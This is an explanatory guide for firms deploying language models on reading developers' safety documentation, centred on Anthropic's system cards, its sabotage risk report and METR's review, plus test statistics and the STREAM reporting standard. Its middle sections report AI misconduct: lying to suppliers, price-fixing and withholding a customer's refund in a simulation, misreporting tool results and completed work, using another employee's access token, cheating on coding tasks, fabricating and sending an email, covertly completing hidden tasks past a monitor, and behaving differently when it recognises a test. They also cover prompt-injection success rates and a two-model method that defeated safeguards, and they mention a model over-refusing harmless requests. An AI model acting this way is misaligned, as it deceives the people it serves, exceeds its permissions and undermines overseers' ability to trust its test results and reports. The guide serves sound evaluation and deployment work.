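# Documenting AI Model Safety Tests for the Firms That Deploy the Models

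## Who makes the model, who deploys it, and what a safety test shows

Large language models are the AI programs behind chatbots, coding assistants and a growing share of office software. A small number of companies train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and far more build products on them without training any themselves. Before releasing a model, the developer tests it for dangerous or dishonest behaviour and publishes some of the results, usually in a *system card*, a document that accompanies the model. Firms that deploy the model must use that document and any tests they run themselves to decide whether it is safe enough for their customers. They need to know what such a record should contain and which results should keep a product off the market. If the model turns out to have a fault, they depend on the developer to fix it.

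### The supply chain

A *provider* develops a model and offers it to others. A *deploying firm* uses another company's model commercially, in its own product or operations. EU law has a narrower term, "downstream provider", for a firm that builds an AI system on a model. A cloud host often sits between the provider and the deploying firm and runs the model on its computers. The user is the person who types the question.

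Suppose a furniture retailer wants an agent that answers customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays small refunds. The provider trained the model and a cloud company runs it. The retailer's developers write the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation), connect the model to the order database, cap the refunds and perhaps add a filter that screens replies. Neumann and Singh (2026) use a similar chatbot in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* to show that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages, so typically nobody sees the whole system.

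How much the retailer manages depends on how it gets the model. The simpler way is to call a hosted model. The retailer's software sends text to the host through an API, a connection between programs, and receives text back. The retailer can read its own prompt, the customers' messages and the replies. It can rewrite the prompt, lower the refund cap or switch to another model. It cannot inspect the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves, and it may not know which filters the provider runs. The provider or the host, depending on their contract, can watch for misuse, block an account, or change or withdraw the model. Customers can see the replies but not the prompt, weights or filters behind them.

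The other way is to download the weights, which some developers publish, and run them on machines the retailer owns or rents. The retailer can then examine the model's internals, train it further and keep the same version for as long as it likes, but it also takes over most of the work of keeping the model safe. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, point out that developers who publish weights often have no practical means of monitoring or correcting what others do with them. Developers also often train one model partly on the output of another. Chae and colleagues found that they rarely disclose this in any standard form, so even with the weights, a downstream firm cannot tell whose standards for refusing requests its model learned.

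Under either arrangement, each side knows things the other doesn't. The provider knows how it trained and tested the model, while the retailer knows that customers are using the refund agent to ask about medication. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration therefore recommends in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that developers should pass information about intended uses down the chain, and that deploying firms should pass back what they changed and what actually happened.

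### A model is not a system

The *model* is the trained network, and the *system* is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters and interface. A safety result applies to whichever one the tester tested, and results for the two can differ greatly.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Fable is on general sale, with extra safeguards against misuse in biology and computer security. Mythos has looser safeguards and goes to vetted customers. Anthropic also tested the shared model on plainly harmful requests in seven languages, in two configurations. Over the API, with no system prompt (text placed before the conversation), the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of them. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, with that product's system prompt, it did so for 99.53%. The system prompt thus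 cut the failure rate about elevenfold, from 5.33% to 0.47%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, from none on the API to 0.34% on claude.ai.

The 5.33% should be interpreted with care because Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the answers it marked as failures discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail. Both runs also left out safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, such as real-time monitoring. Still, the furniture retailer starts from the API, and the better figure came from a run with a prompt written for another company's product. The gap was wider in long conversations about child safety, with 84% rated appropriate on the API and 100% on claude.ai. In discussing that result, Anthropic encourages API developers to add safeguards to their own system prompts.

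A system can also go wrong when each part does its job. Neumann and Singh imagine an employee telling a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a separate classifier labels all of this a mental health crisis. The language model is then given a crisis plan and writes a reply suited to a crisis. The employee was only having a bad afternoon, but ends up with a formal report on file. A test of the language model alone would have found no fault in it.

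### What safety tests look for

A *capability test* measures what a model can do, usually with its safeguards off. Anthropic tested whether its model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and judged that it could.

An *alignment test* measures what the model tends to do unprompted or under pressure. In the same card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 complied more often than its recent models with system prompts telling it to state things it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. This matters much more to the retailer than the weapons result, because if a manager adds "tell customers this is the last one in stock" to the prompt, the model may well say so even if it is untrue.

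Then there are *safeguard tests*, which try to get past the protections. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 produce working attacks on known software flaws. It never got one from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it did get one by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces and having a weaker, second model supply the critical steps. Whether that counts as a pass depends on whether the protection is supposed to hold against an attacker with two models, and attackers are free to use two. (Anthropic expects that the weaker models could have managed about as much unaided.)

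### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose the retailer tests the agent with 60 made-up messages from customers who want refunds they are not owed, and the agent pays no refunds. How often might it still pay one that isn't owed?

If the true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent of one another, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. With n = 60, an agent that fails 1% of the time will come through clean in 55% of such tests. An agent that fails 5% of the time will do so in fewer than one in twenty. The 95% upper bound, U, is the failure rate at which a clean run becomes exactly a one-in-twenty event:

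(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 trials, U is 4.9%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, the bound is close to 3/n for all but small samples. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that nobody in a trial suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review such trials, adds two questions to ask about any "zero events" claim: how thoroughly did the investigators look, and how many patients did they follow, for how long?

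| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures that would still allow in 20,000 such messages |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | about 970 |
| 299 | 1.0% | about 200 |
| 520 | 0.57% | about 115 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | about 29 |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | about 20 |

A firm can also start with the highest error rate it can tolerate and calculate how many trials it needs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses this method and has the owner of the process choose the rate. A limit of one error in a thousand requires about 2,995 trials without an error, a figure the paper offers as an illustration and not as a standard.

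Small tests have some value. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a clean result is strong evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones, and that one can calculate where it becomes weak. A model that fails on 1% of prompts has only a 0.5% chance of passing 520 in a row, while one that fails on 0.1% has a 59% chance.

All of this assumes that trials are independent, but test prompts seldom are. If the retailer's 60 messages are ten versions each of six messages, an agent that handles one version will probably handle the others. Kaur uses a correction from survey statistics, dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how alike their results are. Even a ρ of 0.1 reduces the 60 trials to about 32 effective trials and raises the bound to roughly 9%. Kaur treats the correction as an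 approximation, but correlated results certainly raise the bound.

Language models also pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and compliance the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested each prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, under 20 combinations of random seed and randomness setting. A single try disagreed with the majority verdict on about 7.5% of prompts. Larger models may be more consistent, but a record should still state how many responses the tester drew per prompt and what the tester counted. Anthropic's card for Claude 2, an early model, listed four bad results among 328 prompts, but the testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The failure rate per response matters to customers because responses are what they receive, but Kaur could not calculate it from what Anthropic had published. In a preliminary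 look at nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both the failures and the trials.

The most serious limit is that the bound covers only messages drawn from the same pool as the test messages. The retailer's 60 were in English, polite and about refunds, so they put no limit on failures with angry customers, Spanish-speaking customers, or a customer who pastes in an email containing hidden instructions. If the agent fails only on kinds of messages the test left out, running six million trials instead of 60 would not reveal the problem. To see how much this matters in practice, Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure of textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against each other and under 0.06 against the real queries. But those queries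 came from ordinary use, and the test prompts may resemble real attacks much more closely. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

### From model card to system card

The documents that report these results were much shorter at first. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record. The record's nine sections ran from the model's version and intended use to its test data and caveats. The authors, most of them at Google, worried chiefly about models that worked worse for some groups of people than for others, and their two sample cards described a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. They also had deploying firms in mind, and listed among the cards' readers software developers who build on a model's predictions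 and organisations deciding whether to adopt it. They asked for the version number partly so that people could match known bugs to the right model.

A model card leaves out the rest of the product. In February 2022, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues proposed "system cards" in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* to show how a system's components interact, and Meta, their employer, published a first one for the ranking of posts in Instagram's feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives as the reason that the same image classifier may flag harmful posts in one system and recommend posts in another. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, for an image generator released in 2023, credits both model cards and system cards, and separates changes to the model from filters around it. Practice was uneven, and NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* records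 that Google had published a card for its PaLM 2 model but none for Bard, the chatbot that ran on it.

By September 2026 Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ran to more than 200 pages and put capability, alignment and safeguard tests in one document. Most models come with far less documentation. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public library of model weights, in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had fields specific to safety, but the safety text was often a general warning that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing the test or the conditions under which the model failed. A model's popularity did not predict how much its card disclosed. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 model cards and found that technical categories were present over 90% of the time, while safety-critical ones were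 often present less than 50% of the time.

### What developers downstream say they need

For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 developers who have to work from these documents when building software on models trained by others. They found 13 through Hugging Face and five through their own contacts. They then ran a survey based on the interview themes on Prolific, a site that recruits paid respondents, and kept 86 of 128 people after screening out those without relevant experience. Finally, they sorted 874 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, by type of failure.

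Poor documentation, meaning missing or incomplete records of safety evaluations, tied with lack of staff as the difficulty respondents felt most widely, at 4.26 on a five-point scale of agreement. The ranking means little, since respondents agreed with nearly everything on the list and the lowest score was 3.72. The interviews are more informative. One developer said that public benchmarks often did not match the tasks and fields that mattered to the project. Another said, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough", and described testing a model by picking some questions at random and checking whether the answers looked safe.

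Reliability failures were the most common kind in the incident database, appearing in 50.3% of entries. Another 30.9% involved careless or unintended use, which survey respondents had rated the least important of their concerns. The database covers self-driving cars and much else, so these shares are a poor guide to chatbots. The sample of developers is skewed too. Recruiting through Hugging Face favours people who download weights over people who, like the furniture retailer, call a hosted model, and nearly half of the survey respondents had only a year or two of experience with deep learning.

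Only five of the 18 people interviewed described reading about a model's ethics or robustness before adopting it. Eight said they relied on the companies that made the models to follow good safety practice, often because of those companies' reputations.

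## What the documents for Claude Opus 4.6 tell a deploying firm

In February 2026, Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. It also wrote a report on whether the model might sabotage the organisations that use it, and METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reviewed that report. Suppose the furniture retailer is considering Opus 4.6 for its refund agent and reads the card, the report and the review.

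### Which version, at which setting

Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training. Anthropic tested the final snapshot, the one customers get, unless it notes otherwise. The exceptions include most of the work by outside testers, who had early snapshots, and the tests for dangerous capabilities. For the dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic took the highest score any snapshot achieved, including "helpful-only" snapshots with the safety training removed. That is a sensible way to look for danger, but the scores don't describe any model on sale. Anthropic has also reported a result from the wrong version of a model. In December 2025 it said that the previous model, Opus 4.5, responded appropriately 70% of the time in a test built on real conversations about suicide and self-harm. The figure came from an earlier version of Opus 4.5, and Anthropic later corrected it.

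Customers can also change the model's behaviour through its settings. They can let it reason at length before answering ("extended thinking") and choose one of four levels of effort. Anthropic ran most of its capability tests at the highest level. In one set of safety investigations, it found that turning extended thinking off or setting effort to low made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, but it did not quantify the effect. A retailer answering thousands of questions about delivery dates would probably choose these settings because they are cheaper and faster.

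Anthropic also discloses that, under time pressure, it used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested Opus 4.6. It judged the risk small because it had found no sign of hidden goals in the model, but it conceded that staff in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

### Harmful requests

Anthropic's basic test used about 6,000 handwritten prompts in seven languages. Opus 4.6 gave a harmless response to 99.64% of the requests that broke Anthropic's rules and refused 0.68% of the legitimate ones. Recent models all score near the ceiling on this test, so Anthropic generated 140,000 harder prompts in English. It reworded the harmful ones to hide their purpose and added elaborate justifications to the innocent ones. Opus 4.6 responded harmlessly to 99.18% of the harmful prompts and refused only 0.04% of the innocent ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model, had refused 8.5%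 of the innocent ones, apparently because it treated a long explanation as suspicious. The lower refusal rate is good for the retailer because customers who want a refund often explain at length.

Scores were lower in some long conversations. Anthropic scripted 98 scenarios and ran each ten times with another model playing the user. Opus 4.6 responded appropriately from start to finish in 82% of the conversations about suicide and self-harm, with a margin of error of 11 points.

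When users mentioned eating disorders, Opus 4.6 often referred them to the US National Eating Disorders Association helpline, which has been disconnected since 2023. This finding is more useful to a deploying firm than any of the percentages above, because Anthropic addressed the problem by changing the Claude.ai system prompt, which firms using the model through the API don't get. Anthropic encourages developers to make a similar change to their own system prompts. The card describes several other fixes of this kind, including one for wrong statements about whether helplines keep calls confidential.

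Anthropic reports 99.64% for Opus 4.6 without stating whether the model had a system prompt, whereas it gives separate API and Claude.ai results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The newer model's API score was lower, but the retailer can't conclude from this that Opus 4.6 is safer, because Anthropic adds new prompts to the test between cards.

### Honesty

To measure honesty about facts, Anthropic asked models obscure questions without web search and subtracted the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones to get a "net score". A model that gets 60 questions right and 30 wrong and declines 10 scores 30, while a more cautious model that gets 50 right and 10 wrong and declines 40 scores 40. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had the highest net scores of the Anthropic models compared. At higher effort, it gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score fell. Anthropic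 reports most of these results only in charts.

The retailer's agent will seldom need obscure facts, but it will need to look up orders and report correctly what it found. According to the card, when a tool returned a surprising result, Opus 4.6 sometimes claimed that it had returned the expected one. In one example, a program returned 492 where the correct answer to a maths problem was 491, and the model reported that the program had returned 491. Anthropic traced the computation inside the model and found that it had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this answer had outweighed the tool's. The substitution therefore looks more like a mistake than a plan to deceive. However, once the model had written the false report, internal features associated with deception became active. Whatever the cause, the retailer needs an agent that reports a parcel as lost when the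 database lists it as lost, even if the parcel would normally have arrived.

Anthropic's tests give conflicting evidence on whether Opus 4.6 is more likely than Opus 4.5 to overstate what it has done. Opus 4.6 misrepresented completed work more often in conversations from Anthropic's website and app that users had rated or harm filters had flagged. It did so less often when Anthropic had both models redo the replies in conversations where older models had gone wrong.

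### Instructions hidden in content

A *prompt injection* is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model reads while working for someone else. For example, a customer might forward the refund agent an email that contains an instruction in white text to pay $500. Anthropic reports results for several kinds of agent, with and without extra safeguards such as classifiers that look for injected text.

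| What the agent was using | Attempts allowed | Attacks succeeding, no extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assorted tools (19 scenarios) | 100 | 21.7% | not given |
| Coding tools | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| A computer screen | 1 | 17.8% | 9.7% |
| A computer screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| A web browser (389 scenarios) | 10 | 2.8% | 0.8% |

All rows except the last show results with extended thinking. The model did far worse when operating a computer through its screen than when writing code, so its resistance to injection depends on the task. The test in the first row most resembles the refund agent's work. Gray Swan, an outside firm, ran that test with attacks that had already worked on several models, and Anthropic never saw the scenarios. Extended thinking made Opus 4.6 more vulnerable in that test (the figure was 14.8% without it), whereas it had made earlier Claude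 models less vulnerable. Anthropic couldn't explain this and didn't find it in its other injection tests.

These tests also appear to have used small samples, so the reported rates are imprecise. Every 200-attempt figure for computer screens is a multiple of one-fourteenth, which suggests that the attackers had only 14 goals and reached 11 of them without safeguards and 8 with them. Eight out of 14 is compatible with a true rate between about 29% and 82%. The coding figures for older models are all multiples of one-fortieth. If there were 40 goals, a result of no successful attacks is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

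Anthropic expects real attacks through computer screens to succeed less often than those in the test, because the test placed every injection where the model was sure to find it. Anthropic's extra safeguards are on by default in "many" of its own agentic products. The retailer is building its own product, so it should use the figures in the column without safeguards until Anthropic or the cloud host confirms in writing that the safeguards apply.

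### Agents that go too far

The most relevant result for a refund agent came from a test of business skill. Andon Labs, an outside tester, had Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. It earned more than any earlier model, partly by fixing prices with competitors and lying to suppliers. It once promised a customer a $3.50 refund and didn't send it. In its written reasoning, it decided to keep the money because "every dollar counts" and considered telling her the payment had been processed. It rejected this as dishonest, then considered not replying, since she would probably give up.

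The system prompt had told the model to do what it took to maximise profits and that it would be judged only on its bank balance. Anthropic isn't sure how much that wording contributed to the behaviour, but it advises developers to be more careful with Opus 4.6 than with earlier models when telling it to pursue one narrow measure of success. "Keep refund costs as low as possible" would be an instruction of this kind. Anthropic gives examples from this test but doesn't say how often the behaviour occurred.

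Opus 4.6 gave a more reassuring result when a different system prompt asked it to mislead a user subtly. Its score for cooperating stayed near zero. But a firm that upgrades can't assume that the new model will keep the old one's good results, given how Mythos 5.1 later handled instructions to state low-stakes falsehoods.

Anthropic's staff found Opus 4.6 overeager. When an employee asked it to submit code on GitHub and it wasn't logged in, it found another employee's access token and used that. It cheated on 50% of a set of coding tasks designed to be impossible, and on 23% when the prompt told it to report the problem instead. Instructions didn't help when it was operating a computer through the screen. Asked to forward an email that didn't exist, it sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent it, even when the system prompt discouraged such workarounds. A retailer can limit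 the damage by giving the agent only the permissions it needs, and a refund cap that the payment software enforces is safer than one written in the prompt.

Anthropic also reports that, when instructed to complete a hidden task without attracting a monitor's attention, Opus 4.6 did so better than its predecessors. Anthropic found this concerning but not serious enough to change its decision to release the model.

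### When a model notices the test

All these results are useful to a deploying firm only if the model behaves in tests as it does with customers. A model that recognizes it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, may behave better than it otherwise would, and its test results would then reveal little about how it behaves with customers.

Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. If it misbehaves at rate *f* whenever it takes a situation to be real, testers will measure a failure rate of (1 − *a*) × *f*. With *a* at 45%, the true rate is 1.8 times the measured one. With *a* at 90%, it is ten times the measured one, and if the model recognises every test, the testers learn nothing about *f*. Running more tests of the same kind reduces random error but does not correct this underestimate.

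The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent three working days testing an early snapshot of Opus 4.6. The model was better than Opus 4.5 at identifying tests but mentioned them less often. When the institute asked directly, Opus 4.6 identified a single interaction as a test 45.5% of the time, against 12.5% for Opus 4.5. It mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, against 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A firm can't simply put the 45.5% into the formula, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the question otherwise, and may not change its behaviour if it does.

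Anthropic tried to measure how the model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. It located patterns of activity inside the model that represent being tested, suppressed them, and repeated its automated alignment tests. Suppressing one of the four patterns moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly helping users do harm and obeying harmful system prompts. Opus 4.6 then did worse than Opus 4.5 had without suppression, but still better than Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic points out that suspicion may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also help in real use. However, the suppression was incomplete. In one contrived scenario, the model's internal activity still often indicated awareness of a test after the model had almost stopped mentioning one.

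Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received a first snapshot of the model on January 24 and another two days later. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but it declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often mentioned being tested. In a summary that Apollo co-wrote, the system card states that Apollo's work is not evidence for or against the model's alignment.

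### The sabotage risk report

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, also from February 2026, considers whether Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that lead to a later catastrophe, for instance by corrupting safety research. It concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible". The report does not cover deliberate misuse by people.

Anthropic claims that its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with consistent, dangerous goals of its own. It also claims that its alignment tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6, and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. Even a model with such goals, it argues, would struggle to carry out a long, complicated plan under Anthropic's monitoring without being caught. It then works through eight routes to catastrophe, including tampering with the training data of future models and skewing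 decisions inside governments. For each, it estimates how often the model would have to misbehave, how difficult the actions would be, and what would hinder them.

Most of the eight concern the use of Opus 4.6 inside Anthropic, and none resembles a refund agent. Anthropic discusses the overeagerness and aggressive pursuit of goals found in its tests, but sets them aside as unlikely to contribute to any of the eight. That is reasonable in an argument about catastrophe, but it means that "very low" has no bearing on whether the retailer's customers will get their $3.50.

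One passage does cover outside deployments, where Anthropic has no monitoring aimed at sabotage and relies on users and researchers to report what they notice. Inside the company, an automated monitor checks at least 10% of most employees' prompts to Anthropic's coding tool. If the retailer wants its agents monitored for working against its instructions, it will have to do that itself.

### METR's review

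Anthropic gave METR its unredacted sabotage risk report and answered more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk is very low but not negligible. It was less satisfied with the report's reasoning and found significant problems in three of the four main claims.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
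|---|---|---|
| Current training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Significant issues | Mostly |
| The alignment tests found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Yes |
| The model very probably can't hide such goals from the tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The model's limits make ambitious sabotage very difficult | Significant issues | Yes |

The second and third rows have to be read together. METR accepts that Anthropic looked and found nothing, but isn't convinced that Anthropic would have found a problem if there had been one. Its main reason is evaluation awareness, since many of the tests used artificial scenarios that the model could probably recognise as tests. METR wanted a deeper study of how that recognition affected the results.

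The reviewers had also seen misbehaviour that the alignment tests had not caught. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is loose because METR used a different set-up and a different method of detecting cheating for each model. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in over 10% of runs. None of this suggests a secret plan, but the alignment tests may have missed other faults too.

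METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

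In its summary of the review, METR (2026) says it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. A firm that adopts a model on the day of release doesn't have this evidence, and its customers' use of the model helps produce it. The evidence is also limited, because Anthropic wasn't monitoring outside use for sabotage and less obvious failures could have gone unreported.

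### Redactions and independence

Anthropic removed five passages from the public report. It withheld four to protect intellectual property, because it saw too little public benefit in publishing them, and one because it thought publication would help people misuse the model. METR read all five and judged that publishing them would disadvantage Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although it thought part of one passage could have been released. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions. Outside readers can't check redactions themselves, so an assessment of them is one of the more useful things a reviewer can provide.

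In return for access, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement and gave Anthropic the power to veto publication of the review. METR disclosed this, along with the one change it made at Anthropic's request, a rewording of a minor point about how training had changed since Opus 4.5. It hopes to limit Anthropic's power to redactions in future. The veto didn't prevent criticism. METR's separate *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of automating research with catastrophic results. Still, readers see only the reviews that a provider allows to appear, so a veto weakens even a favourable review that no one censored. Time was also short. The UK institute had three days, and Apollo got its first snapshot less than two weeks before the card was published.

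### How the record changed after release

The card begins with a changelog, which a firm should check before relying on a saved copy. The entries from February 6 to March 6, 2026 correct a few capability scores by fractions of a percentage point, mostly because a better detector had caught the model cheating. They also add a link to the sabotage report and narrow how the card describes an earlier promise to write such reports, from "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to "all future frontier models". No entry changes a safety result. However, METR reports that Anthropic privately told it about methodological problems in the card's test of hidden tasks, which had probably made Opus 4.6 look more capable of covert action than it was. The error was on the cautious side, but a customer could not have learned of it from the card.

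Anthropic revised the sabotage report more, sending back a new version on March 3 in response to METR's draft. The changes led METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. METR expected the public version to follow and published reviews of both versions so that readers could compare them.

Later documents cover newer models. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reassessed the risk from misaligned behaviour and rated it very low, but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic's 186-page Risk Report of August 2026, which covers February to July, raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios (2026) in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The new rating also covers models stronger than Opus 4.6,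 so the retailer can't tell from it whether the model it uses has become riskier. Opus 4.6 was still on sale in August, when a report of a new failure in it appeared.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the August report, notes that Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which led it to revise its assessment of chemical and biological risk. A system card describes the safeguards a provider intends to run, but they may not actually be running, and in this case Anthropic itself didn't know about the gap for most of a year.

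### What the retailer can use

The warnings are the most useful part of the record, because the retailer can act on them without knowing exact rates. It can keep profit targets out of the prompt, correct the helpline, restrict the agent's access to passwords and tokens, and compare what the agent tells customers with what the order database returned. Anthropic also advises against giving the model powerful tools in settings where it may read what looks like evidence of serious wrongdoing by an organisation, because in simulations it occasionally leaked such material to regulators or the press. The retailer can reduce this risk by denying the refund agent access to email it doesn't need, such as the legal department's.

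Most of the scores are harder for the retailer to use. The one that seems to fit best comes from the retail part of τ²-bench, which tests how an agent handles orders and returns for simulated customers under a shop's rules. Opus 4.6 scored 91.9%, so it failed with about one customer in twelve. Anthropic counts this as a capability result and doesn't divide the failures by type, so the retailer can't tell how many were unfinished exchanges and how many were refunds that broke the rules. The model was also running at maximum effort, which the retailer may not want to pay for. The injection results are hard to apply too, because the tests used other people's tools and the better scores relied on safeguards the retailer may not have.

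Some of what the retailer needs isn't in the documents at all:

- how often the model pays a refund that isn't owed, or tells a customer that it has paid one when it hasn't
- how much worse the safety results are at low effort
- which of Anthropic's injection safeguards protect customers who use the API
- which faults Anthropic has repaired in the model itself, and which only in the prompt of its own product

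The retailer can measure the first two itself, using its own prompt and a test copy of its order database, but only Anthropic can answer the others.

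## STREAM: a proposed standard for reporting a safety test

Some of the results in the Opus 4.6 card were hard to use because Anthropic had left out a sample size or a setting. Medical researchers had similar trouble with reports of clinical trials, and they now have CONSORT, guidelines for what such a report should contain. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed something similar for AI safety tests, the "Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". The standard covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that measure whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They started there because experts seem to agree more about which abilities would be dangerous in that field than in most others.

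STREAM's eight authors included staff of METR, GovAI, a research institute, and SecureBio, which builds biological tests for AI models. The three lead authors separately extended an earlier checklist by Luca Righetti, one of the eight, then merged their drafts and took comments from 23 outside experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final draft to score two published reports, which showed where readers interpreted a criterion differently. Consulting the companies probably made the standard more practical but may also have made it milder, since the authors changed or dropped criteria that reviewers considered too sensitive.

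STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. A report earns a full point for meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting only a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 normally apply to one test. The information has to be in the report itself, even if the developer or the test's designer has published it elsewhere. The score reflects the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a bad test can earn full marks if the report lets readers see that it is bad.

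### What the criteria require

A report should first say who might misuse the model, how, and which of its abilities would help them. STREAM's sample text describes a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. A test of laboratory troubleshooting is relevant to this group because its members lack practical technique. It would reveal much less about the risk from a state weapons programme, which can hire people who have that technique. The report should also state which scores would indicate that the model has or lacks the ability, and whether the testers chose those scores before running the test. Testers who choose them afterwards can make almost any result look acceptable. The report should include at least one sample question, because "bioweapons knowledge" could mean recalling a fact or planning an experiment.

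The report should next state the number of questions, the format of the answers and the origin of the answer key. A model can guess at multiple choice, and errors in the key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. If people graded written answers, the report should give the graders' qualifications and how often they agreed. If another AI model graded them, the report should name it and say whether anyone compared its grades with experts'. Automated graders sometimes favour answers from models of their own family.

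*Elicitation* is the work testers do to get a model's best performance, for example by rewording prompts, supplying tools or allowing several attempts. A determined attacker would do the same, so a low score after little elicitation isn't reassuring. The report should identify the version tested, list the safeguards that were on, and describe the elicitation, including any limits on time or length. A model that refuses dangerous questions will fail a test of dangerous knowledge even if it could answer them all correctly. But removing safeguards doesn't always raise scores. One OpenAI model scored higher on two of these tests with its safeguards than without them, so both versions are worth testing.

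For results, STREAM requires suitable summary statistics, a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. The average shows what the model usually does, but the best run matters too, because one good answer might be enough to do serious harm. The report should also give results under other conditions, such as with different tools, or state that the testers didn't try any.

Readers also need something to compare the score with, preferably the performance of human experts. The report should give the number of experts, their qualifications, how much time they had, what they could look up and how they were paid. Experts who are rushed or bored score lower than they could, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. Comparing each model only with the one before it is risky, because each increase can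 look small while the total becomes large.

The remaining criteria connect the scores to the decision to release the model. The developer should state its conclusion, the evidence behind it, and what results would have led to a different one. It should also predict how much better users will get at drawing out the model's abilities over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if it publishes the weights. It should disclose how long its staff had to consider the results before release and whether they disagreed. In one of STREAM's invented samples, three of eight members of a safety team dispute the risk rating. A deploying firm would want to know about such a dispute before releasing a product under its own name.

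### How a 62% changes its meaning

In this invented example, a developer reports a test of laboratory troubleshooting in one line: "The model scored 62%." Each row adds a fact that STREAM would require.

| What the developer adds | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Very little. It looks like a mediocre exam mark. |
| Human experts averaged 40%. | The model beats specialists, which is alarming. |
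| The experts had to find every correct answer in each list. The model had to pick only one. | The two scores aren't comparable. |
| On the experts' version, the model got 21 of 50 questions right, or 42%. | It seems level with the experts, but the 95% interval runs from 29% to 56%. |
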